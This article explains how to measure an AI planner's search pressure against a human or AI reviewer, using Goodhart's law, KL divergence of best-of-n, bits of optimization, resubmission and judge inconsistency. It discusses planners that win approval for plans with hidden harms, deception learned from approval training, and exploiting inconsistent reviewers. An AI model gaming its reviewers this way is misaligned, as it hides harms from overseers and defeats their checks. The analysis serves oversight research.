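# Measuring Selection Pressure on AI Plans: Candidates, KL Divergence and Bits of Optimization

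## What does it mean to measure how hard a planner searches for approval?

Selection pressure on an AI plan is the amount of searching that went into making the plan score well with whoever approves it. A person or a second AI system often has to approve an AI system's plan, such as a delivery schedule or a plan for a software project, before anyone acts on it. The system writing the plan can draft several versions and submit the one most likely to pass. It searches much harder if it drafts three million versions than if it drafts three. Machine-learning researchers have a few ways to measure how hard a system has searched, most of them taken from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication.

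Interest in such numbers comes largely from AI safety. One common hope is that powerful AI will be safe enough as long as people have the final say over its plans. *How to solve deception and still fail*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a tempting version of this hope, in which people give the system detailed feedback, stay honestly informed about what its plans would do, and decide which ones go ahead. It adds that training a system on human approval normally teaches it to deceive the people who approve. Search alone can have a similar result without any deceptive intent, because a search for good-looking plans will tend to find any that look better than they are.

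### Approval and value

The *planner* is the AI system that produces candidate plans. The *reviewer* is the person or model that scores, approves or rejects them, often from a short summary, since a full plan can run to hundreds of pages. The search aims for a high *approval score* and selects the plan that scores highest. A plan's *true value* is how good it is by the standard people care about.

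Suppose the planner drafts plans for moving a company's goods from a port to its warehouses. Each summary lists the cost, the delivery time and the number of trucks. A reviewer can judge most plans sensibly from those figures, and a high score will usually go with a good plan. But a problem that the summary leaves out can't lower the score.

Approval and value can differ even when the reviewer sees the plan itself. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, measured both for the same plans. They had language models write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. The 126 participants picked the plan in a pair that they thought would help them more. Each then worked through one plan from the pair, assigned at random, with a calculator or web search and a 180-second limit. The researchers counted a plan as helpful if people using it answered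 accurately and quickly, after correcting for each person's skill.

Across 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts at using the plans, people preferred the more helpful plan in 52% of the maths pairs and 56% of the trivia pairs, where chance would give 50%. Six reward models (models trained to predict which answer a person will prefer) did little better, at 51% to 60%. People tended to prefer short plans and plans that echoed the wording of the question, though these were no more useful. Balepur and colleagues examined the 129 cases in which people had preferred an unhelpful plan and found that people missed unexpected flaws, were drawn to steps that looked good on the surface, and distrusted methods they did not know.

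The result has limits. People did better with either plan than with none, so both plans in a pair were often decent and the difference between them was hard to spot. A reviewer might do much better when one plan is plainly bad. Still, the gap appeared even though nobody in this study had searched for plans that would win votes.

### Goodhart's law

Economists and social scientists noticed this problem long before AI. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, which arguably came earlier, similarly says that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt that number. A planner that searches for plans with high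 approval scores turns a measure of true value into a target.

Random error alone is enough for more search to make things mildly worse, because the approval score overstates the chosen plan's value by more. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with an average of zero and the same spread. A plan that scores 2 then has an expected true value of only 1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the amount by which a score exceeds the average divides between value and error in proportion to their variances. If the planner searches harder and finds a plan that scores 6, its expected true value is 3, so the overstatement grows from 1 point to 3. The high scorer is still the best bet available, so a company that only wanted the best plan would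 lose nothing by choosing it, but a company that also made promises to its customers based on the score would probably fail to keep them.

Under these assumptions, more search never lowers the expected true value. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that under other assumptions, where very large errors are common enough, the highest scores can correspond to lower true value.

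Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort the ways in which a score and a goal come apart into four kinds:

- In *regressional* failure, choosing the highest score also chooses for error in the score, as in the sums above.
- In *extremal* failure, the search reaches plans so unlike ordinary ones that the usual relation between score and value no longer holds.
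- In *causal* failure, somebody intervenes to raise the score in a way that does not raise the value, because the link between the two did not run in that direction.
- In *adversarial* failure, an agent with different goals exploits the score for its own ends.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates regressional failure with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Tall players do tend to be better, but the team will disappoint anyone who expects the trend to hold in full. The paper illustrates causal failure with someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain.

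*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use, and that the regressional kind does not feel like something Goodhart's original law was about. The historical point may well be fair, but the regressional effect occurs wherever the score is imperfect, so calculations for plan review need to include it, whatever it is called.

The kinds of failure also matter for measurement because they seem to appear at different amounts of search. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that, roughly, regressional failure appears at the lowest levels of optimization, followed by causal, extremal and then adversarial failure as the pressure rises. This is an informal judgement, not an experimental result. If it is approximately right, a good record under light search is weak evidence about how a proxy will do under hard search, since the proxy can look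 sound until the search reaches plans unlike those it found before. They add that one certainly could not trust a human's judgement of proposals that a search had heavily optimized to look good to that human.

### Where the search starts from

To measure how hard a planner has searched for approval, we need to know what it would have produced otherwise. This baseline, called the *reference distribution*, is the set of plans the planner would produce if nothing were selected for approval, together with their probabilities. A language model literally has such a distribution, because it draws each piece of text at random according to probabilities it has computed. The same request can therefore produce a different plan each time, with some plans appearing often and others almost never.

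The simplest way to search from this baseline is *best-of-n*: draw n independent candidates and keep the one with the highest approval score. It works well. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI describes using it with WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. Keeping the best of only 4 answers significantly improved human preference ratings. Keeping the best of 64 beat a version trained with reinforcement learning (training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely), perhaps in part because 64 attempts could visit many more websites. Forbidding selection altogether would mean giving up improvements like these.

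Nearly all the plans in the logistics planner's reference distribution are harmless, but one in a million carries a serious harm because it would send tankers of a toxic chemical through a crowded residential district. The reviewer doesn't learn of this because the summary leaves out the route. The short cut makes the plan cheap and quick, so it earns the top score, which no harmless plan matches. The planner's *base harm rate* is the probability that a plan drawn from the reference distribution carries a serious harm that the reviewer does not see. Here it is one in a million, but that figure is made up, and a real company would not know its own. A reviewer who read drafts at random would probably never come across such a plan. A planner that searches for the top score is more likely to find one, and the harder it searches, the more likely this becomes.

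In a made-up case, we can stipulate the true value of every plan. Experimenters have to measure it, which takes a great many careful human judgements, and those are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of a human. They called its score the "gold" reward, trained other reward models on labels it generated, and then searched for outputs that those models scored highly. The trained models' score, called the proxy reward, corresponds to approval, and the gold reward stands in for true value. As the researchers point out, the experiment does not capture any mismatch between the gold reward and what people want.

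### KL divergence, nats and bits

Selection changes the odds of each plan, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*, measures by how much overall. For each plan, divide its probability after selection by its probability in the reference distribution. (This quotient is the plan's *density ratio*: how many times likelier selection has made it.) Take the logarithm of the ratio, and then average these logarithms over plans as they occur after selection:

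KL divergence = sum over all plans of: P(plan after selection) × log [ P(plan after selection) / P(plan in reference) ]

Suppose that half of the planner's reference plans go by road and half by rail, and that after selection 90% go by road. Road has become 1.8 times as likely and rail 0.2 times as likely. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.59 and −1.61. Their average, weighted by the shares after selection, is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37.

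That answer is in *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give the same quantity in *bits*, and since one nat is about 1.44 bits, the answer is 0.53 bits. If selection had left only road plans, the result would have been 0.69 nats, or one bit. Each bit of selection halves the possibilities. OpenAI gives the general rule that if a search keeps drawing until a sample lands in a chosen subset, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. Manheim and Garrabrant describe selection similarly, as a threshold that a state of the world must reach to count as permissible. A threshold that one draft in eight reaches amounts to three halvings, or three bits.

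KL divergence is zero only when selection leaves the distribution of plans unchanged. It also depends on the order of the two distributions, so it matters that we average over the plans after selection. Swapping the distributions in the road and rail case gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37.

A related quantity, *bits of optimization*, applies to a result the planner has already produced. It is the base-2 logarithm of one over the fraction of reference outcomes that score at least as well as that result. If one in eight reference drafts scores at least as well as a plan, the plan represents three bits of optimization.

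### What the number is for

People want a number partly to compare searches. One planner might draft a thousand plans and submit the best, while another might train for a week on the reviewer's past scores and submit its only draft. Counting drafts misses the optimization done in training, but KL divergence applies to both planners. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, it could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples to get that far, because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. OpenAI also warns that "not all nats are equal". Gao and colleagues go further and advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods, because they found that reinforcement learning uses much more of it than best-of-n for a similar effect. KL divergence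 is more reliable for comparing searches that use the same method.

Measuring the search might also help predict when true value will fall. *Overoptimization* is the range of search in which a higher approval score brings less true value. Gao and colleagues wanted to know how its size changes with scale, so they could predict how far one can safely optimize against a learned model. In their experiments, the gold reward, which stood in for true value, rose and then fell as the search continued. They expected adversarial failure to play no part in this because the GPT-3-era models they used were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and they caution that their curves may break down for systems that can.

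A *selection budget* limits in advance how much selection against the reviewer the planner may use. One proposal of this kind is the *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of its options, weighted by reference probability, instead of taking the best one. The logistics company could tell its planner to choose this way from the top 1% of drafts, but it would then have to decide whether 1% was cautious enough. Demski and Garrabrant find the idea appealing but risky, because shrinking the fraction will seem to improve performance while the risk rises, until a failure that may come suddenly.

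## How is selection counted in candidates, in KL divergence and in bits?

A company could set its planner's selection budget at 64 drafts, 3.17 nats or 6.8 bits, and all three figures could describe the same search. They differ because each measures a different quantity. For best-of-n, we can calculate all three by hand if the planner rarely writes the same plan twice.

### Bits of optimization

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first defined optimization in bits in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), to measure how well a mind steers the world towards the outcomes it prefers. His calculation is the one already given for plans, but it works for any outcomes that we can rank, as long as we can measure the size of a set of them. For a finite set, we can count the outcomes.

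Suppose the logistics planner had only eight possible plans, all equally likely, and it produced the second best. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the plan represents two bits of optimization. The best plan would represent three bits and the worst zero. Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives 19.9 bits for a result that only one random try in a million would match. Real results can be far less likely, and the logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. In Yudkowsky's example, we would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

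Yudkowsky was writing about outcomes, but he notes that the same approach works for plans if we can say how good we expect each plan's consequences to be. In plan review, we rank plans by approval score and use the reference distribution to find the probability of a score at least as high as a given plan's. Only one reference draft in a million scores at least as high as the tanker plan, so the plan has 19.9 bits of approval.

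A search can produce a different winner each time, so we also need a number for the search as a whole. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) defines the optimization in an action as the average number of bits over the outcomes the action might lead to. We can average over the possible winners of a search in the same way.

### Objections to counting in bits

The number of bits depends heavily on the baseline. Yudkowsky describes the number as how improbable the result would be if nothing were optimizing, so someone has to decide what would happen in that case. If we treat every string of a thousand letters as equally likely, any readable plan represents thousands of bits, even one that the planner writes half the time. If the baseline is instead the planner's ordinary drafts, the number depends on how good those drafts are. A very capable planner's drafts may already be excellent, so its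 best plan represents few bits, although the same plan would represent many against a weaker planner's drafts.

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem", because that distribution already contains most of what we want to know about which goals are hard to reach. That seems right for minds in general, but a language-model planner is an easier case because we can draw plans from its reference distribution and score them. The company still has to choose the request. "Write a delivery plan" and "Write a delivery plan that our reviewer will approve" lead to different reference distributions. With the second request, some of the selection is already in the baseline, so the measure leaves it out.

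Another objection is that the definition uses only the ranking. Armstrong points out that it measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only a tiny bit better, is "not one to fear". *Towards Measures of Optimisation* adds that the second best of three outcomes ought to count for more when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. The post tries measuring how much better each outcome is than the worst one, but the result then depends on how bad the worst outcome is. Adding a catastrophe to the list can therefore change the result, even if the catastrophe has no chance of happening. The post ends without a satisfactory measure.

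Best-of-n picks the same plan whether the reviewer marks out of 10 or out of 100, so it makes sense for the measure to use only the ranking and ignore the scale too. However, a company can't tell from the bits whether the winner beat the next plan easily or narrowly.

Critics also complain that the definition leaves out how much computation the search takes. Several commenters on both Yudkowsky's post and Armstrong's noticed that it doesn't count attempts, so a program that blindly tries everything gets the highest score. Defenders replied that a blind search normally runs out of time before it achieves anything, so it scores no bits. Even so, the same search will do better in ten years than in ten minutes, so the number of bits depends on the hardware and the deadline as well as the program. Another commenter compared subtraction with finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical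 formula. Random guessing can have the same chance of success at both, which gives both the same number of bits, yet a pocket calculator can subtract and nobody knows an efficient general method for satisfying the formula.

I think that is, for plan review, the least worrying of the three objections.

A planner that knows its reviewer well might write a one-in-a-million plan on its first attempt, and the reviewer has as much reason to be suspicious of that plan as of the best of a million drafts.

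### The KL divergence of best-of-n

KL divergence describes the whole distribution of submitted plans instead of a single result. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, which we can derive in a few steps if no two plans get the same score.

Each plan has a rank u between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of reference plans that score lower. A plan with a rank of 0.9 scores higher than 90% of them. The rank of a single random draft is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

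The winner of n drafts has a rank below u only if every one of the drafts does. Each draft falls below u with probability u, and the drafts are independent, so the probability for all of them is u multiplied by itself n times, or u^n. Taking the derivative gives the density of the winner's rank:

density of the winner's rank = n × u^(n−1)

A random draft has a density of 1 at every rank, so this expression is also the density ratio for a plan of rank u. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves the same result more generally. With 64 drafts, the best plan becomes 64 times as likely. The ratio is below 1 for ranks under about 0.94, so selection makes all but the top 6% or so of plans less likely.

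The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winners:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u)

To find that last average, consider the winner's value of u^n. Since the winner's rank is below u with probability u^n, the quantity u^n is itself equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The natural logarithm of such a number averages −1. So n × log u averages −1, log u averages −1/n, and we get:

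KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If the planner instead keeps the top fraction q of plans, as a quantilizer does, every surviving plan becomes 1/q times as likely, so the KL divergence is log(1/q). *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that when the density ratio is capped at M, so that no plan can become more than M times as likely, keeping the top 1/M of plans gives the highest scores.

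The KL divergence of best-of-n is almost one nat less than log n. Taking exactly the top 1/n of the distribution would give log n, and OpenAI remarks that best-of-n is roughly like doing this, but the winner often falls outside the top 1/n. With 64 plans per batch, more than a third of batches contain none from the top 1/64.

The table gives the results for several values of n. The last column is the average number of bits of optimization in the winning plan.

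| Drafts (n) | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence (bits) | log₂ n (bits) | Average bits of optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 16.7 |

All the measures grow slowly. Going from 64 drafts to 60,000 takes more than 900 times the work but only about triples the KL divergence.

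### One search, several sizes

The last column comes from the harmonic number of n, which is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The same sum gives the average lifetime, in hours, of the longest-lasting of n light bulbs, if each lasts an hour on average and is no likelier to fail when old than when new. The first bulb fails after 1/n hours on average, the next after a further 1/(n − 1) hours, and so on, until the last bulb burns alone for one more hour. A random draft's optimization, measured in nats, follows the same distribution as a bulb's lifetime, and the winning draft is the one with the most, so it corresponds to the longest-lasting bulb. For 64 drafts the harmonic number is 4.74, so the winner averages 4.74 nats, or 6.8 bits.

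So a best-of-64 search measures 4.6, 6 or 6.8 bits, depending on what we want to know.

- The KL divergence of 4.6 bits tells us how much likelier selection has made a typical submitted plan. Two to the power of 4.6 is about 24, so the typical plan is about 24 times as likely as before.
- The 6 bits of log₂ n give the most that selection can do for any one plan, which is to make it 64 times as likely. The one-in-a-million tanker plan could rise to about 64 in a million.
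- The 6.8 bits of optimization tell us how rare the winning score is. The average is above 6 because some batches get lucky: about one batch in ten contains a draft from the top 1/640.

A single random draft involves no search and has a KL divergence of zero, but it averages 1.44 bits of optimization, because by luck it will beat at least some of the other plans the planner could have written. A few bits in one plan are therefore poor evidence that the planner selected anything. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* argued that if we knew any real optimizer would reach at least 100 bits, a result with 10 bits would be evidence against an optimizer.

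It is also hard to infer from one plan how many drafts the planner compared. Suppose a company learns that a submitted plan scores exactly at the cutoff for the top 1/64 of reference drafts. The best single guess is that the planner compared about 64 drafts, but that score would be more than half as likely with 16 drafts, or with 160, as with 64. To know n, the company would need to record the drafts or see many submitted plans.

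### When drafts repeat

OpenAI stated the formula for distributions in which every individual output has probability zero. Language models don't meet this condition, because they can write the same text twice, but researchers have commonly applied the formula to them as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that for language models the formula gives only an upper bound, and that the true KL divergence can be much lower.

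Their counterexample has only two outputs, which are equally likely. Suppose these are a road plan and a rail plan, and the reviewer prefers road. Best-of-n submits the rail plan only if all n drafts are rail, which has probability 1/2^n. With four drafts, that probability is 1 in 16. The true KL divergence is then 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. More drafts change the true divergence little, since the planner already submits the road plan nearly every time. It never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 nats for 64 drafts and grows without limit.

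The error depends on how often drafts repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that, in nats, it is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent drafts are identical. This is four times the expected number of identical pairs among n drafts, since they contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If no plan has a probability above δ, the formula is accurate as long as n²δ is much smaller than 1. For 64 drafts, the error is below 0.01 nats if no plan has a probability above about one in 800,000.

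That condition is often stricter than necessary. When the researchers tried the formula on sets of equally likely outputs, its estimate stayed close to the true KL divergence while n was well below the number of outputs. The true KL divergence levelled off once n reached about that number. They also tested Gemma 9B, a Google language model, and found that the formula's estimate was clearly too high even at around 20 drafts for questions with short, predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?"

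The formula should work well for the text of full plans, because a planner will hardly ever write hundreds of pages the same way twice. But thousands of different texts can describe the same few plans. If half the planner's drafts use road transport and half use rail, selection can shift the choice of transport by at most one bit, however large the KL divergence for the text. A company that cares about routes and suppliers may therefore be measuring a lot of selection that only affects phrasing.

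A flat KL divergence can also be misleading. Another of Beirami and colleagues' examples has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. The KL divergence soon settles at about 1.4 nats, because the search almost always returns the second-best output. It rises again at around 10,000 drafts, when the search starts to find the best one. Anyone who stopped measuring at 1,000 drafts would probably conclude that further search would change nothing.

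The researchers propose an estimator that adjusts for repeats. It uses the winner's probability under the reference distribution, ε, which a language model can compute for its own output. Let m be the probability that n drafts would all miss that output, so that m = (1 − ε)^n. Then:

estimated KL = m × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − m) × log[(1 − m)/ε]

When the winner is a very rare text, m is close to 1 and the estimate is close to the value from the usual formula. When the winner is common enough to appear in nearly every batch, m is close to 0 and the estimate is close to log(1/ε). In the road and rail case with 64 drafts, ε is 1/2 and the estimate is log 2, which is the correct value.

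The estimate is never higher than the value from the usual formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is never below the true KL divergence. They have not proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests were consistent with it. The estimate can vary a lot between runs if the winner depends on whether a particular rare output appears, so it is best to average over several runs.

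*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) addresses the same problem for *soft best-of-n*, which picks a draft at random, with higher-scoring drafts more likely to be picked. It gives an upper bound that researchers can estimate directly from samples, and the bound stays close to the exact value in its numerical examples.

### What the selection buys

Beirami and colleagues also work out how much approval a company can get from best-of-n. They define the *win rate* as how often the selected plan outscores a fresh draft from the reference distribution, with a tie counting as half a win. The win rate can't exceed n/(n + 1), because the fresh draft has the same chance of being the best as each of the n candidates, which is 1/(n + 1).

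The win rate can reach at most 80% with 4 drafts, 98.5% with 64 and 99.9% with 1,000. Going from 64 to 1,000 drafts raises this limit by little more than one percentage point, while the KL divergence nearly doubles. Repeats also lower the win rate. In the road and rail case it never passes 75%, because half of the fresh drafts are road plans that tie with the winner. We can't tell from these win rates whether the selected plans are any better in true value, because the approval score decides which plan wins.

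A planner could instead keep drafting until a plan passes a fixed threshold. If a fraction w of reference drafts would pass, the KL divergence is log(1/w), as it is for keeping any top fraction, and the planner needs 1/w drafts on average. To match best-of-64's 3.17 nats of KL divergence, the company would set a threshold that about one draft in 24 would pass, so the planner would need about 24 drafts on average instead of 64. A limit on the number of drafts therefore does little to limit selection unless the company also fixes the rule for choosing between them. Best-of-n does slightly better on approval for the same KL divergence, with a win rate of up to 98.5% against 97.9%.

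If the company doesn't know what fraction of drafts would pass, Beirami and colleagues show that it can count the drafts the planner needed, M, and add up 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1). If the fourth draft passes, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83 nats. An estimate from one run is very rough, since it is zero whenever the first draft passes, but the average over many runs is correct.

### Other measures of the same shift

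Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives a different proof of the upper bound, which helps explain why the actual KL divergence can be lower. The proof starts with random waiting times, like the lifetimes of the light bulbs. For the longest of n such times, the KL divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Mroueh then converts waiting times into scores and scores into outputs. By a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, applying the same conversion to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. The divergence shrinks if the conversion turns many different waiting times into the same output, and the formula is exact if the conversion is one-to-one.

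Beirami and colleagues assumed that there are finitely many outputs and that no two outputs have the same score. Mroueh's proof requires neither assumption, so it is more realistic when reviewers give many plans the same score.

The same inequality implies that best-of-n shifts the distribution of plans by less than the formula gives when the reviewer is inconsistent, for example if they would give the same plan 7 out of 10 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday. A reviewer who marked completely at random would cause no selection, no matter how many drafts the planner wrote.

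Mroueh extends the bound to several other ways of comparing two distributions. The table gives some of them for best-of-64.

| Measure | Upper bound for best-of-n | n = 64 | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | log n − (n − 1)/n | 3.17 nats | The average log-ratio, over selected plans |
| Forward KL | n − 1 − log n | 58.8 nats | KL divergence with the two distributions swapped |
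| Chi-squared | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 31.3 | The average density ratio of a selected plan, minus one |
| Total variation | (1/n)^(1/(n−1)) − (1/n)^(n/(n−1)) | 0.92 | The most that the probability of any event can change |

The forward KL divergence is so large because best-of-64 almost never submits a plan from the bottom half, and this measure grows sharply when selection makes ordinary plans rare. Total variation is of little use for rare harms because it limits the change in probability only to 0.92, and that limit alone would allow a one-in-a-million harm to become likely.

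Mroueh also covers the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable setting called the order. KL divergence is the member of order 1. Higher orders give more weight to the plans whose probability rose the most. For 64 drafts, the bound rises from 3.17 nats at order 1 to 3.47 at order 2, and approaches log n, or 4.16 nats, as the order increases. The 4.6 bits and 6 bits in the earlier comparison are therefore the same kind of quantity, and differ only in how much weight they give to those plans.

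### True value at every n from one pool of drafts

A company can't learn from these numbers how true value changes as the planner searches harder, so someone has to measure it. One way is to run best-of-n many times for each n and average the true value of the winners. This wastes a lot of drafts, because best-of-64 uses 64 drafts to produce one winner, and the results don't help estimate best-of-16.

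*WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its web-browsing model, describes a better method. The researchers draw one pool of N samples, take the highest scorer from every possible group of n samples in it, and average the winners' true values across all the groups. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many pools would be correct.

The average can be computed without going through the groups one by one. If the pool is sorted from the lowest approval score to the highest, the plan in position i wins a group only when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 plans below it. The plan therefore wins C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) groups, and its weight in the average is C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

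Suppose the company draws five plans, and careful study gives them the true values in the table below. The plan with the highest approval score is rather poor.

| Position by approval | True value | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 | Weight, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
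| 4 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 (highest) | 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| **Estimated true value** | | **5.0** | **5.6** | **5.1** | **4.2** | **3.0** |

For n = 2 there are ten possible pairs. The top plan wins four of them, the next wins three, and so on, so the estimate is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.6. As n grows, the estimates rise and then fall as the flawed plan wins more of the groups. The company gets an estimate for every n from 1 to 5 by measuring the true value of only five plans.

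The estimates become less reliable as n approaches the size of the pool. At n = 5 the estimate depends entirely on the top-ranked plan, and another pool might easily have had a good plan in that position. A problem that doesn't occur in the pool can't affect the estimates, so a pool of a few thousand drafts would almost certainly miss the tanker plan.

The results also depend on how well the true value is measured. *WebGPT* used a second reward model, trained on separate data, as a substitute for human preference. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64, but the researchers expected it to become too optimistic at large enough n, because hard search against the first model would eventually exploit errors in the second too. With that caution, the method estimates the true value for each n and the formula gives the KL divergence, so researchers can plot one against the other.

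## How is selection counted when plans are revised, resubmitted or produced by a trained planner?

The best-of-n formula fits a planner that writes n separate drafts and submits the one that scores highest. Few approval processes are that simple. A company might reject a plan and ask for another, explain what was wrong with it, or approve it one stage at a time. The planner's developer might also have trained it on past approvals. We can count some of the selection in each of these cases, but often not all the selection that matters.

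### Resubmission until approval

Suppose the logistics reviewer answers only yes or no, and after each no the planner writes a new draft without learning anything from the refusal. The approved plan is then a random draw from the reference plans that pass, as with a fixed threshold, so the KL divergence is again log(1/pass rate). The number of attempts before approval doesn't change this value.

Suppose ordinary plans pass 20% of the time and harmful ones 90%, because the harm is hidden and the shortcut that causes it looks like good planning. Harmful plans are so rare that the overall pass rate is still 20%. The selection is then log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, and the planner needs five drafts on average to get one approved. Harmful plans are 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as common among approved plans as among drafts, so the tanker plan goes from one in a million drafts to 4.5 in a million approved plans.

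A stricter reviewer can make this worse. If only 1% of ordinary plans passed but 90% of harmful plans still did, the selection would be 6.6 bits, and harmful plans would be about 90 times as common among approved plans as among submitted ones.

Limiting the number of attempts doesn't change which plans get through. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this kind of process. If each draft is accepted with probability s, and is both correct and accepted with probability a, the chance of ending up with a correct answer after at most N drafts is:

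chance of success = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The bracketed term is the chance that the reviewer accepts any draft, and a/s is the share of accepted drafts that are correct. Allowing more attempts raises only the bracketed term. With a 20% pass rate, a limit of five drafts would leave a third of jobs without an approved plan, and a limit of 20 would leave about 1%. The same share of approved plans would be correct under either limit.

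Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the same ceiling in computer programs. They let language models keep writing solutions to short coding problems until one passed the standard tests, then checked it against a much larger set of tests. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and tried several penalties for a wrong program that had passed the standard tests. Even when they ignored the compute used by the attempts, the best maximum number of attempts was often below 10.

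That is consistent with the claim that the number of attempts makes no difference, because some problems are harder than others. A problem that takes many attempts is probably hard, and on hard problems a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. The formula log(1/pass rate) applies to each job separately, and a long run of rejections suggests that the job has a low pass rate. A company that applied its average pass rate of 20% to every job would underestimate the selection on its hardest ones.

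The pass rate for flawed plans also depends on which model writes them. Iyengar found that wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early and fairly weak model, passed the standard tests 1.5% of the time, while wrong programs by GPT-4o passed 31% of the time. Stronger models write fewer wrong programs, but a larger share of those pass the tests. A company that upgrades its planner would need to measure the pass rates again.

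The company can count submissions and rejections and estimate a pass rate from them, but it can't see drafts that the planner discarded before submitting. If the planner submits the best of 64 drafts each time, log(1/pass rate) measures only the reviewer's selection and leaves out the planner's.

### Sending the same plan back

A planner may also resubmit a rejected plan unchanged. Suppose each review independently has a 20% chance of approving any plan. A plan then has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten reviews. With unlimited resubmissions, every plan eventually passes, so the review provides no protection. The approved plans have the same distribution as the drafts, and the KL divergence between them is zero.

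Resubmitting the same plan is better than asking for fresh drafts when the harm is hidden and the reviewer tends to like it, because harmful plans stay at one in a million. It is much worse when the reviewer can see the flaw, because a reviewer who catches it 95% of the time has a 64% chance of missing it at least once in 20 looks.

Conference peer review has a similar problem because authors can resubmit rejected papers. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) defines the "resubmission gap" as the difference between the threshold a conference sets and the one that accepted papers meet once resubmissions are counted.

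How much a planner gains depends on why the reviewer's answers vary. If one plan in five always passes and the rest never do, the pass rate is still 20%, but resubmitting achieves nothing. AI reviewers seem to fall somewhere between these extremes:

- *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that AI judges repeated their own verdict 86% of the time at a setting that makes their output fairly random, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time.
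- In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three models gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of conversations.
- *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small models that gave identical ratings in 92% and 97% of cases. The more consistent one agreed less with human ratings.

Going by the first of these figures, a planner would do better to resubmit a rejected plan to a different judge than to the same one. Given the last result, consistency alone is not a good enough reason to choose a reviewer, since a consistent reviewer may make the same mistake every time.

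The company could ask for several opinions and take a majority vote, but this helps only if most judges are right about most plans. Iyengar compared nine opinions with one. With nine, the judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones on difficult science questions. On maths problems, they accepted 5% more wrong answers and under 3% more right ones. Voting mostly reinforced shared mistakes there, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges.

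### Revision with feedback

Reviewers usually say why they rejected a plan. This gives the planner a better idea of what a good plan looks like, but also of what this reviewer notices and overlooks.

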